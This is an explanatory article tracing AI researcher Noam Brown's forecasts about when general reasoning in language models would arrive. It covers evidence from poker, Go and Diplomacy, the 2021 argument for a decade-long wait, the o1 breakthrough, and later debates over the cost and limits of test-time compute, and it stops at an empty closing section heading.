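# Noam Brown on how quickly reasoning models arrived: his forecasts and how he revised them

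## What test-time compute is, and what poker, Go and Diplomacy showed about it

Noam Brown is an artificial intelligence researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He built the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker and later helped create o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. In late 2021, he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was far off because language models had no general way to improve by thinking longer. He expected researchers to need at least a decade to find one, but they found it in two or three years.

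The forecast depended on the difference between two uses of computation. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and the developer pays for it once. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, so someone has to pay for it with every question. For years, almost all the money went into training. In *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a 2026 lecture, Brown noted that training costs grew rapidly while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a penny.

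### Which problems reward extra time

More computation at the moment of answering helps with only some problems. Brown's standard example of one where it doesn't help, which he gave in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, is naming the capital of Bhutan. Someone who doesn't know it can think for two years and be no more likely to get it right. A Sudoku may be hard to fill in, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute, so a solver with enough time can try possibilities until one fits. Brown uses the term "generator–verifier gap" for this difference between how hard it is to produce a correct solution and how hard it is to recognise one. He places problems on a spectrum, with Sudoku near one end and Bhutan at the other, and uses "reasoning" to mean problems where considering more options helps. He concedes that other researchers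 define the word differently.

When right answers are much easier to recognise than to find, a solver can succeed more often by making more attempts, even if it gets no better at each one. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% for 14 attempts and about 90% for 45.

Both assumptions matter. Without a way to recognise the right answer, there is no way to pick out the two or so right answers among 45 attempts. The usual fallback is to take the most common answer, which works only when the right answer is the most common. Brown's slides cite Minerva, a language model whose score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when its developers sampled repeatedly and took the most common answer. The gain levelled off before 100 samples. On independence, Liu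 pointed out in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's lecture, that repeated samples from one model may be correlated and duplicate the same mistake. If all 45 attempts share one misconception, they are little more useful than a single attempt.

The starting chance of success matters too. At 1% per attempt, a solver needs 69 tries for an even chance, and at 0.1% it needs 693. Brown made the same point less formally in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, when the interviewer asked how a model that had seen only a slow method of sorting lists could find a fast one. Brown answered that a million monkeys at typewriters would eventually find the fast method, and its speed would make it easy to notice, but the search would take a very long time. Good prior knowledge points the search in promising directions. On this view, training and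 test-time compute multiply each other's effects, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

### Poker before and after search

Brown's own evidence came from games, starting with poker. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the table, and bets over four rounds. The two-player no-limit version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to work through. Programmers therefore built a smaller version of the game, called an "abstraction", which grouped similar hands into buckets and allowed only a few bet sizes. They solved the smaller game in advance, and the program used the stored solution to play the real one. As with pre-training, nearly all the computation happened beforehand, so the program could respond immediately. Research groups entered their programs in an annual competition, which Brown says became a contest to scale up models.

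In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico, with $120,000 in prize money to make them play seriously. Claudico lost heavily, by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a bet one player must make at the start of each hand, and poker researchers use it as their unit.) *DeepStack*, a paper on a rival program, attributes such results to the information that abstraction throws away. It also cites tests of four abstraction-based programs, including leading entries from the 2016 competition, all of which a suitable opponent could beat by more than 3 big blinds a hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

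Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played four specialists in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money for the specialists to divide. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) put the statistical significance at 99.98% in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

Before the match, Libratus played against itself for about 3 million core hours, which Brown says cost roughly $100,000 in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. This produced a strategy for a simplified version of the game, which he and Sandholm called a blueprint. Libratus looked up its moves in the blueprint for the first two betting rounds. When it reached the third, it built a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solved it during play, using 1,200 processor cores and keeping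 the new solution consistent with the blueprint. It solved the rest of the hand again each time the opponent bet.

Solving afresh also let Libratus compute a response to an unusual bet size, such as $101. A program working only from a table has to treat that bet as the $100 bet it knows, and opponents can exploit the rounding. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) also describes a third component, which added to the blueprint during the match based on how the opponents played.

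The match alone can't show how much of this was due to search, because Libratus also differed from Claudico in other ways. Brown and Sandholm ran a cleaner test in their 2017 subgame-solving paper. They simplified one stage of a reduced form of poker by sorting its roughly 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets into 200, 2,000 or 20,000 buckets. They measured each blueprint's exploitability, meaning how much more it loses to a perfect opponent than ideal play would, then added search and measured again. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, lower is better, and the last column uses the search method that did best in this game.

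| Buckets in the blueprint | Blueprint alone | Blueprint plus search |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

Making the blueprint a hundred times finer cut exploitability roughly in half. Adding search to the crudest blueprint cut it to a sixth, making that program about a third as exploitable as the finest blueprint without search. This is the strongest piece of evidence in Brown's early work, because only the search changes within each row.

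However, search based on a wrong assumption could make the program worse. The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to that point. It did nearly as well as the best method in the game above, but in another reduced game, with a blueprint of 30,000 buckets, it raised exploitability almost tenfold, from 41 to 397.

Libratus could search only late in a hand, because each search ran to the end of the game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced a way to stop partway and estimate the rest, using orders of magnitude less computation. Brown used this kind of search in Pluribus, a program for six-player poker that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon announced in July 2019. Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against 15 professionals, with one copy of the program and five humans at the table, and won with more than 95% significance.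 Fortune (2019) listed Darren Elias, a four-time World Poker Tour champion, among the players it beat. Pluribus cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores. Better training algorithms probably explain part of the fall from $100,000, but the cost fell even though six-player poker is a larger game than the one Libratus played.

### Go and Diplomacy

Test-time compute also mattered in Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, spent about 30 seconds per move running Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Brown told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo was noticeably worse than top humans when made to move instantly, and that people underrated this at the time. His lecture slides show that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was superhuman with search but well below that level without it. Jones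 (2021), working outside Brown's circle, provided further support in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, finding that training compute and test-time compute could substitute for each other in the board game Hex.

Brown also helped build Cicero, which Meta announced in late 2022 and which combined planning with language. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private conversations, form alliances and break them. Cicero reached roughly the top 10% of human players with what Brown calls a very small language model, of about 2.7 billion parameters. A separate planning system chose the actions, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Because that system planned only for Diplomacy, it would not have helped the language model answer a question about chemistry.

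In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that in his work on poker, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, letting a program think before acting was equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. He gave this estimate in conversation and did not set out a calculation. The table above allows a rough check for one game. If a hundredfold increase in buckets halves exploitability, reducing it from 684.6 to 113.3 that way would take a blueprint about 180,000 times finer. This figure is close to the top of Brown's range, but it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because it extrapolates far beyond a short trend and about 276,000 times as many buckets would leave no simplification. The check doesn't apply to Diplomacy, and it leaves out the computation that search uses on every hand.

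### Why the methods stayed in their games

A gain of that size would have been very valuable in a language model, but each search method depended on the structure of the game it was built for.

Go's search method did not carry over even to poker. In Go both players see the whole board, so a program can pick the best move by looking only at the current position and what may follow it. Brown and Sandholm used a coin-toss game to show why this fails when information is hidden. Player 1 sees how a coin has landed and may either sell it or play on. On average, selling earns Player 1 50 cents after heads and loses 50 cents after tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses the side, winning a dollar from Player 1 if the guess is right and losing a dollar to Player 1 if it is wrong. Player 2's best policy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Swapping the two selling prices raises that to three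 quarters, although the guessing stage is unchanged, so a search that looks only forward from the guess cannot find either answer.

Poker programs got round this by keeping track of every hand the opponent might hold. With two hidden cards there are 1,326 possibilities, which is manageable. Omaha, a form of poker with four hidden cards, has about 270,000. In Stratego, a board game with 40 concealed pieces a side, Brown puts the count close to 40 factorial, which is too many for the poker methods to work. Games with more than two sides are difficult for another reason. A strategy that is guaranteed not to lose on average in two-player poker has no such guarantee at a table of six or in a negotiation. Pluribus did well without that guarantee.

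In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm described the techniques behind Libratus as "application-independent". That was fair, but only for games with fixed rules, a known set of actions and a payoff at the end. In February 2023, in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown called the poker and Go methods "relatively domain specific" and said that a truly general way of using extra computation would unlock a great deal. Such a method mattered most for language, where the existing ones were hardest to apply because somebody who asks a model for a proof or a legal opinion supplies no list of permitted moves to search and no rule for scoring the answer.

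## The forecast of a decade or more, and the result of 2023 that overturned it

In December 2017, eleven months after Libratus won its match and before Brown had done any work on language, someone asked him during a public Q&A on Reddit what AI would still be unable to do in ten years. He recalled in the 2026 interview for The Transcript Desk that he had been more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within that time, and had added that if one did, he would be very afraid of AGI.

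That wording comes from his memory. Sandholm and Brown (2017) answered 13 questions in a Reddit session that month, archived as *Science AMA Series*, and none of the answers there is about novels. Brown may have made the forecast in another session, or the archive may be incomplete.

The archive holds two joint forecasts by Sandholm and Brown. They expected their line of research to reach all games with hidden information in 10 to 15 years, and thought some real-world uses, such as negotiations and auctions, might take 10 years or might take 50. They named the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft as likely next steps, and those came quickly. Brown later recalled on No Priors, a podcast hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, that by 2019 OpenAI had beaten human experts at Dota 2 and DeepMind had beaten grandmasters at StarCraft II. The forecast for all games with hidden information has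 between one and six years left.

The forecast about novels expires in December 2027. With about a year and a half left, Brown said it was "not looking great". In 2017 it had seemed unthinkable to him that a machine could write a single coherent sentence, but by 2026 he thought models could probably write thought-provoking short stories. He saw length as the main remaining obstacle. A novel runs to at least 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and a person may take more than a year to write a good one. He even thought existing models could probably write one with enough scaffolding, meaning a program that divides the work among many calls to the model.

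It isn't clear what would settle the matter. Brown said he wouldn't move the goalposts, but he also said he would want only light scaffolding, then granted that in 2017 he would have accepted a heavily scaffolded novel as sufficient for AGI. When the interviewer, Francois Chaubard, asked whose thoughts the novel had to provoke, Brown conceded that the question was fair. The forecast has no named judge, so people could still argue about it well after the deadline.

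### The argument of late 2021

By late 2021 Brown was at Meta, working on Diplomacy. Over a meal, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, asked for his AGI timeline, meaning his estimate of when AGI would arrive. Brown said it was a long way off. His later accounts of the conversation contain an argument with four premises:

1. Pre-training alone will become too expensive before it produces superintelligence.
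2. Getting there therefore requires something more, a general way for language models to reason.
3. Nobody has such a method.
4. Finding one will take at least ten years.

It follows that AGI is at least a decade away, provided that "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean the same thing. Brown switches between the two terms, but someone who thinks AGI is a much lower bar could accept the first premise and still expect pre-training to reach AGI.

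The first premise is about the cost of larger models, not whether they would keep improving. Brown explained it on No Priors, some time after Cicero's release in November 2022 and before he left Meta. He guessed that the largest models of the day cost about $50 million to train. He could imagine a $500 million model within a year or two, and perhaps a $5 billion one from a very large company or the US government, but a $100 billion model seemed unrealistic. That left room for about a hundredfold increase in spending. He estimated that a Go program without search would need 100,000 times more scaling to match one with search. Multiplying a $50 million training cost by that factor gives $5 trillion.

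The Go figure is only an analogy, since nobody had measured how much search helped in language. Brown also had a more direct reason for doubt. According to TubeGraph's machine-written summary of a later interview, he had noticed that models kept getting smarter but still struggled with tasks as basic as tic-tac-toe. In June 2025 he told Latent Space that even GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning, made mistakes at tic-tac-toe, though its moves were legal. But he thought a future GPT-6 might play perfectly without reasoning.

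Sutskever surprised Brown by agreeing that pre-training alone wouldn't be enough, but suggested that the missing method might not be so hard to find. Brown didn't know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Brown later said that they had some success by then, but not yet a general method.

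Only the last of the four premises is known to be false. Brown dates the convincing results to October or November 2023, about two years after the meal, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, just under three years after it. The third premise was true when he stated it. In 2022 researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by asking it to write out its steps, but Brown regarded this as the model reproducing the kind of reasoning it had seen people write down. The first two premises are harder to judge because reasoning models arrived before anyone had scaled pre-training alone as far as they could afford, so nobody knows whether it would have fallen short.

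The last premise also had the least support. Brown told Latent Space that his reason was that reasoning was a big unanswered research question, but that doesn't point to ten years in particular. His own experience might have suggested a shorter wait. After the 2015 defeat at poker, he worked out how much search could add, then spent about a year working almost non-stop to scale it up for the 2017 match. But he had also seen how poorly such methods transferred, even from one game to another.

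### How good the record is

Brown told the Sutskever story publicly only after he knew the outcome, in December 2024 in Redpoint's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* and again in June 2025 to Latent Space. The ten-year figure and the remark that the problem took two or three years both come from TubeGraph's summary of the Redpoint interview. In the 2025 telling, Brown said only that he had thought AGI was "quite far away" and that reasoning would take a long time. His admission that he was wrong makes the story more credible, but after three years people can easily remember a vague impression as a round number.

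The No Priors interview is better evidence of what he believed before the breakthrough. In it he laid out the first three premises much as he would later. He named reasoning as the big thing missing from language models and called how to supply it a "trillion dollar question". He gave no date for AGI, saying only that there was still a long way to go, and didn't estimate how long the reasoning problem would take. He also didn't mention the meal with Sutskever, though Latent Space's interviewer remembered hearing about it on No Priors, presumably in a different episode.

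He did offer two shorter guesses. He said an AI that could write the next *Harry Potter* was "maybe" five years away, close to the deadline of the forecast he had once made with over 90% confidence. He also didn't think it was crazy that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within five years if somebody solved reasoning in a truly general way. He was prepared for such a proof to cost a million dollars per token.

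The second guess was conditional, so it doesn't contradict a ten-year estimate for reasoning, but it would be an odd guess from someone who was sure the condition couldn't be met in time. Brown also suggested a possible solution, which was to improve a model's chain of thought at each step instead of just letting it run, as prompting did. He named mathematics and computer code as good places to try this. He deliberately kept the suggestion abstract, but it was fairly close to what he would soon be working on.

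### What happened at OpenAI

Brown moved to OpenAI in 2023. Its openness to test-time compute surprised him, since the company had made its name with large-scale pre-training. Many of his new colleagues wanted reasoning for a different reason. They believed they had plenty of computation but would run out of training text first, a limit they called the data wall, and they hoped reinforcement learning would get more out of the data they had. On No Priors, Brown had doubted that data was the bottleneck and expected cost to be the problem. The same research served both aims, so they didn't have to settle the disagreement.

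The team wanted a model that could recognise a mistake, go back and try another approach. They had many discussions about how to do this, and several people tried different methods. Eventually, Brown told Sequoia Capital, they felt they should at least try letting the model think for longer, as a baseline to compare other methods against. The model then began to backtrack and correct itself, though no one had designed it to.

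A language model writes one token at a time and can't erase anything. But it can write that its last step was wrong and resume from an earlier one, and the correction affects what comes next because the model's own text feeds into each new prediction. The result resembles search, with the model proposing moves and judging them in ordinary language. Unlike the game-playing methods, it doesn't need anyone to supply a list of moves and a scoring rule.

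Hunter Lightman, a colleague, was at first less convinced than Brown. He had spent most of his roughly two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, and had helped build several specialised systems for it. Then the team trained a model with the new method and various fixes, and it beat all of those systems on their mathematics tests. That score helped change his mind, as did the model's chains of thought, which showed it getting stuck, writing that something was wrong and stepping back to look for a better path. He had waited a long time to see this and had come to think he never would, because a language model only predicts the next token.

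Lightman also thought Brown was being modest about his own part. Their early one-on-one meetings all seemed to be about test-time compute. Lightman recalled that Brown asked several times during the project why they didn't just let the model think for longer, and that the results improved each time they tried it.

These are recollections from people on the team, and the Sequoia Capital interview accompanied the launch of their product. OpenAI has said little about the training. Ilge Akkaya, the third researcher in that interview, said only that the o1 models learn to think through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Brown discusses in his lecture slides, provides some outside support. Its answers became longer and more accurate as reinforcement learning went on. This shows that longer answers developed during another company's training, though it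 doesn't prove that the extra length caused the extra accuracy.

Brown described early "signs of life", followed by more attempts and better signs, rather than a single decisive experiment. In October or November 2023, the evidence convinced him that this was the missing paradigm and would be a big deal. According to TubeGraph, the change in the model's behavior struck him more than the immediate gain in its scores.

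### Doubts inside the company

Plenty of people who could see the same results were less impressed. OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and had less computing power, so scaling up reasoning meant taking resources from other work. Brown told Latent Space that colleagues argued over whether the company was focusing too much on the idea, whether it was really a big deal and whether it would generalise. The last worry was reasonable, because a model that had learned to backtrack in mathematics might have learned a skill useful only in mathematics, much as Cicero's planner was useful only in Diplomacy.

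One researcher left OpenAI for a competing laboratory after the discovery but before the company announced o1. They later told Brown they had thought OpenAI was overrating the reasoning models. They reconsidered only when o1 came out and their alarmed new colleagues redirected the whole laboratory's research towards it. Brown's mistake in 2021, when he had no access to OpenAI's work, looks less surprising given that someone inside the company could see the results and still underrate them.

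### Why it came when it did

In June 2025, Brown explained the timing mainly by arguing that extra thinking helps only models that are already fairly capable. Researchers had tried chain-of-thought prompting on very small models and got almost nothing from it, then saw gains with larger ones. He thought that applying the reasoning approach to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have been nearly useless, and compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess.

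He didn't claim to know where the threshold lies, and he thought reasoning models could have come earlier than they did. Latent Space's hosts went further, proposing that OpenAI couldn't have reached o1 without first building GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o. They called this an untested hypothesis. Testing it would mean applying o1's training to an older model and measuring how much it improved.

When one of the hosts suggested that smarter base models and better data might account for the timing, Brown said he didn't think those were the only reasons. He said that years of earlier work at OpenAI had contributed to the result, including work that hadn't produced a reasoning model at the time, and that faster models had made it easier to repeat experiments. He gave the company particular credit for recognising the early signs and investing heavily in them.

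Brown had said earlier, on No Priors, that the six-player poker result would have been possible 20 years sooner if people had known the approach. That remark was about poker, and it doesn't imply that reasoning models could have been built without waiting for GPT-4. The poker program, Pluribus, learned by playing against itself, so it needed the right algorithm but no large model or collection of human text. Language also needed a base model good enough to make use of such an algorithm, and better search methods would not have supplied one 20 years earlier.

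The 2025 explanation also suggests where the fourth premise went wrong. Brown told Latent Space that pre-training and reasoning are not independent paradigms, because reasoning depends on pre-training. The late-2021 argument seems to treat them as independent, with pre-training approaching its cost limit and reasoning still an unsolved, separate research problem. If reasoning depended partly on the quality of the base model, then each of the larger models companies were already paying for also made the research problem easier. On this reading, Brown judged how hard the problem was for the models of 2021, when much better ones were only a year or two away.

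## The public revision, September 2024 to June 2025

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, about a year after the results that had convinced Brown, and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contained two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy rose with reinforcement learning in one chart and with test-time compute in the other.

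Both charts showed roughly straight lines, but the compute axis was logarithmic, meaning that each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. Such a line has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, estimated that each axis covered about a hundredfold range and that accuracy in the test-time chart climbed from about 20% to about 80%. That makes b about 30. If a model scores 20% with 1 unit of compute, it scores 50% with 10 units and 80% with 100, so the first 30 points cost 9 extra units and the next 30 cost 90.

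Ord thought many people had misread these charts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he pointed out that readers are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential progress. These charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line meant that costs grew exponentially while the gains stayed constant, which is typical of brute force.

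The scores themselves were a large improvement for 2024. An appendix to the announcement gives these AIME results, with GPT-4o as the model without reasoning:

| Model | One answer per question | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The main text gives GPT-4o's score as 12%. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per question and ranked them with a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93%.

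Ord noted that repeatedly sampling an ordinary model also produces straight lines on such charts, so their shape couldn't show that o1 was better than brute force, though he guessed that it was. The table gives his guess some support. Voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by about 4 points, while o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o when each gave a single answer. But GPT-4o would have gained more if a reliable checker had picked from its answers instead.

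OpenAI's programming results show how much a checker can raise a model's score. The company trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. Random submissions from the same pool of candidate programs would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, because the contest's grader was now picking out the right programs.

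On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in three sciences, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 24 in chemistry and 8 in biology. If the biology questions depend more on knowing facts, these differences fit Brown's distinction between problems that reward thinking and factual questions, such as what the capital of Bhutan is.

### A shorter timeline without a date

Around the launch of o1-preview, Brown told Sequoia Capital that the model's implications mattered more than its abilities. People had worried that AI would plateau because pre-training was becoming so expensive, but he said a second way to scale, still mostly unused, meant the ceiling was "a lot higher" than many had appreciated. He also conceded that longer thinking brings diminishing returns. When asked to define AGI, he said everybody had their own definition. He had joked earlier that outsiders would know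 OpenAI had reached AGI when the company took down its job listings.

He was more emphatic in a talk at a San Francisco conference on 22 October 2024, which TED released as *AI Won't Plateau*. According to the machine-generated captions on VoiceTube, he said he used to worry about a plateau too but was now more confident than ever that it wouldn't happen. He expected progress to speed up "in the coming months" and ended by asking the doubters whether they wanted to bet.

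In the talk, Brown also gave more detail on his poker evidence. Letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. He first thought this was a bug. He had spent the first three years of his doctorate scaling up his models by a factor of 100.

He then applied the same tradeoff to language models. A company could get a better model by raising its training budget from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, or by spending ten cents a query instead of a penny. Which is cheaper depends on the number of queries. If either tenfold increase gives the same improvement, and the larger training run costs $3 billion instead of $300 million, the extra $2.7 billion would pay for the extra nine cents on 30 billion queries. A company that answers a billion queries a day would reach that number in a month,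 so it should train the bigger model for everyday questions and save the long thinking for rare, valuable ones.

Brown gave the fullest statement of his revised view in an interview that Redpoint published on 6 December 2024, recorded the day before o1's full release. This report relies on machine-written summaries of the interview, so the wording of his answers is approximate. According to TubeGraph, Brown said that reasoning had taken two or three years instead of a decade. Other research questions remained open, but he thought none would be harder than those already solved, and he predicted that progress would accelerate in 2025. TubeGraph's second summary links this optimism to a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company basically knew what it had to do to build AGI. Brown said many OpenAI researchers shared that view.

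All of this implies a shorter timeline, but Brown did not tell Sequoia Capital or Latent Space when AGI would arrive, nor did he give a date in the TED talk. Neither summary of the Redpoint interview contains a date. He told Redpoint that he would rather drop the term AGI, partly because he expected people to keep an advantage in physical tasks for a long time.

His statements don't imply a date either. In 2021 he argued that AGI would arrive no earlier than about 2031, because reasoning alone would take that long. That lower limit disappeared when reasoning arrived in 2023. His claim that no remaining problem is harder doesn't set a new limit, because it doesn't specify how many problems remain. If there were four and each took two or three years, researchers would need eight to twelve years to solve them one after another, or at most three to solve them in parallel. The claim also depends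 on his judgement of how hard unsolved problems are, and he had just explained how badly he had misjudged one.

By June 2025, he was naming some of those problems. He told Latent Space that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing, which he called probably one of the most important unsolved research questions. An expert poker player can get a good sense of an opponent within a dozen hands, while the poker programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. He also doubted that language models could become superhuman just by playing against themselves, as Go programs had. The only aim in Go is to beat the opponent, but a model that tries to defeat another by setting it mathematics problems may just set 30-digit multiplications, which are hard for the other model but teach it nothing interesting.

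None of this had made him more pessimistic. He said events since o1 had been "pretty on track" with what he expected, though he had published no figures to check that against. When asked what models would be able to do a year later, he said they would handle a lot of remote work beyond software engineering, which was the closest he came in these interviews to a forecast with a deadline.

### What eight orders of magnitude would buy

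Brown based his case for a high ceiling on what people would pay. He told Redpoint that a ChatGPT query cost about a cent in 2024, and that he thought people would pay millions of dollars for a solution to one of society's most important problems. An increase from $0.01 to $1 million is eight orders of magnitude. In late 2021 he had expected pre-training to grow by only a few more orders of magnitude.

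With logarithmic returns, multiplying the spending by 100 million yields eight equal improvements, one for each tenfold increase. At 30 points each, the first two would raise a model's AIME score from 20% to 80%, leaving little room for further gains on that exam. The other six would have to come on harder problems, and the o1 charts don't show how much a tenfold increase would improve results on those.

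Repeated guessing gives a rough baseline for what the money could achieve. A million dollars buys 100 million attempts at one cent each. With a perfect, free checker, that many attempts give an even chance of solving a problem the model gets right once in about 144 million tries.

Brown asked his TED audience who would pay more than a dollar for a new cancer treatment, then a thousand dollars, then a million. The audience was pricing a treatment that exists, but a laboratory pays for an attempt that may fail. If a million-dollar run has a 10% chance of success, each success costs $10 million on average. That may still be a bargain for a cancer drug, but few other answers would be worth that much.

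Developers also used up much of this range quickly. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, Forethought put the most expensive version of o3, the model that followed o1, at about $3,000 a task. That is five and a half orders of magnitude above a cent, and another 300-fold increase would bring the price to about a million dollars. An untrained person could do the same task for $3. This version of o3 scored 88%, up from 32% for o1, though OpenAI had also tuned it for the test.

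Falling costs would allow more computation at the same price, and Brown stressed to Latent Space that models were also learning to think more efficiently. On some questions o3 thought for longer than o1-preview, but the difference wasn't radical, and its answers were far better. Ord expected the cost of a given result to fall about fourfold a year, which would bring the $3,000 task down to $3 in five years. Brown suggests in his 2026 lecture slides that a capability costing $1 million might cost $100 a year later, a fall that would take between six and seven years at Ord's rate.

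### The limit of waiting time

When Latent Space asked what might stop test-time compute from improving models by 2030, Brown named cost and waiting time. He called cost a soft barrier like the one facing pre-training, and waiting time "the strongest case for long timelines".

Each test of a reasoning model takes at least as long as the model spends thinking. Researchers can spend more money to run more tests at once, but that doesn't make each test shorter, and they often need to see one result before they can choose the next experiment. A project that needs 100 experiments in a row would take under two weeks if each test took three hours, but almost six years if each took three weeks.

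The delays were already noticeable with o1. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, reported in *OpenAI o1 Results* that o1 took 70 hours to work through 400 puzzles, while GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took 30 minutes.

Brown said this limit would matter more in some fields than others, and that it could be serious in drug discovery. Even if a model designs a drug that extends human life, people have to take it for years before anyone knows whether it works. An accurate simulation of human biology might shorten that wait. Brown didn't think one existed yet, but he hoped AI would help build one.

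Dividing the work among many copies of a model partly eases the time bottleneck, because the copies can work at the same time, while a single chain of thought has to be written in order. Brown's slides note that sampling many answers in parallel takes less time but uses compute less efficiently. He still cited the time bottleneck in a later interview, Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*.

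### Ord's objection about training

Ord found a further reason for doubt in OpenAI's other chart, which covered reinforcement learning. In October 2025 he estimated that its line was half as steep as the test-time line, so a tenfold increase in compute added about 15 points instead of 30. By that estimate, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fitted this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range. Epoch AI argues in *How far can reasoning models scale* that such a chart must count only the compute spent on reasoning training, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pre-training.

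Companies could afford such poor returns at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. In Ord's illustration, if reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times as much adds 10%, and the total barely changes. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and concluded that timelines should be longer. Further progress would have to come mostly from longer thinking, which raises the cost of answering every question.

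This is a serious objection to expecting the pace of 2024 and 2025 to continue through spending alone. It is weaker as a forecast of overall progress, because it describes the gains from more compute with roughly the same methods and is based mainly on one kind of mathematics exam. Brown had told Redpoint that plenty of easy algorithmic improvements remained. He also thought that reasoning benefits from better pre-trained models, in which case the same amount of reinforcement learning could achieve more with a stronger base model.

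### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A computer can check a numerical answer or run a program, but it has no similar test for a business plan. Brown said that even well-established researchers often asked him whether reasoning models would ever succeed outside mathematics and coding. They had some reason to ask. In OpenAI's launch results, people comparing anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some tasks that were mainly about writing.

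In June 2025, Brown cited Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes a report, as an "existence proof" that models can succeed at tasks where success is hard to verify. No simple test can identify the best possible report, but the product was popular and he thought it wrote reports extremely well.

It disproves the claim that gains occur only on checkable tasks, but doesn't show that they come as quickly on other tasks. Brown's evidence was the product's popularity, not a measured comparison. A research report is also a fairly favourable case, because a reader can check many of its facts.

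Latent Space host Alessio raised the harder case of a report that looks good but contains mediocre information. Brown replied that people can tell good reports from bad ones, and that if they couldn't tell two outputs apart, improving the score wouldn't matter much. His answer is reasonable for a product meant to satisfy its readers. It's less convincing for advice on a 20-year investment, where two plans may look equally good today and one may still lose all the money.

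### Why others moved their dates less

The same evidence led some people to a much smaller revision. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from early 2025, a safety researcher judged that o1 and o3 had left AGI timelines largely unchanged, or perhaps shortened them by a year. The post cited two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. After the o3 announcement, the Metaculus forecast for "strong AGI" moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, but it had ranged between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. A similar market on Manifold moved from 2030 to 2029.

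The post suggested that forecasters might already have allowed for something like o1, since chain of thought was not a new technique. That would explain most of the difference from Brown, whose estimate for one step of the argument shrank by eight years or more when a general reasoning method arrived in 2023. Someone who had always expected the method within a few years learned only that it had come roughly on time.

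## Faster than expected again, July 2025 to December 2026

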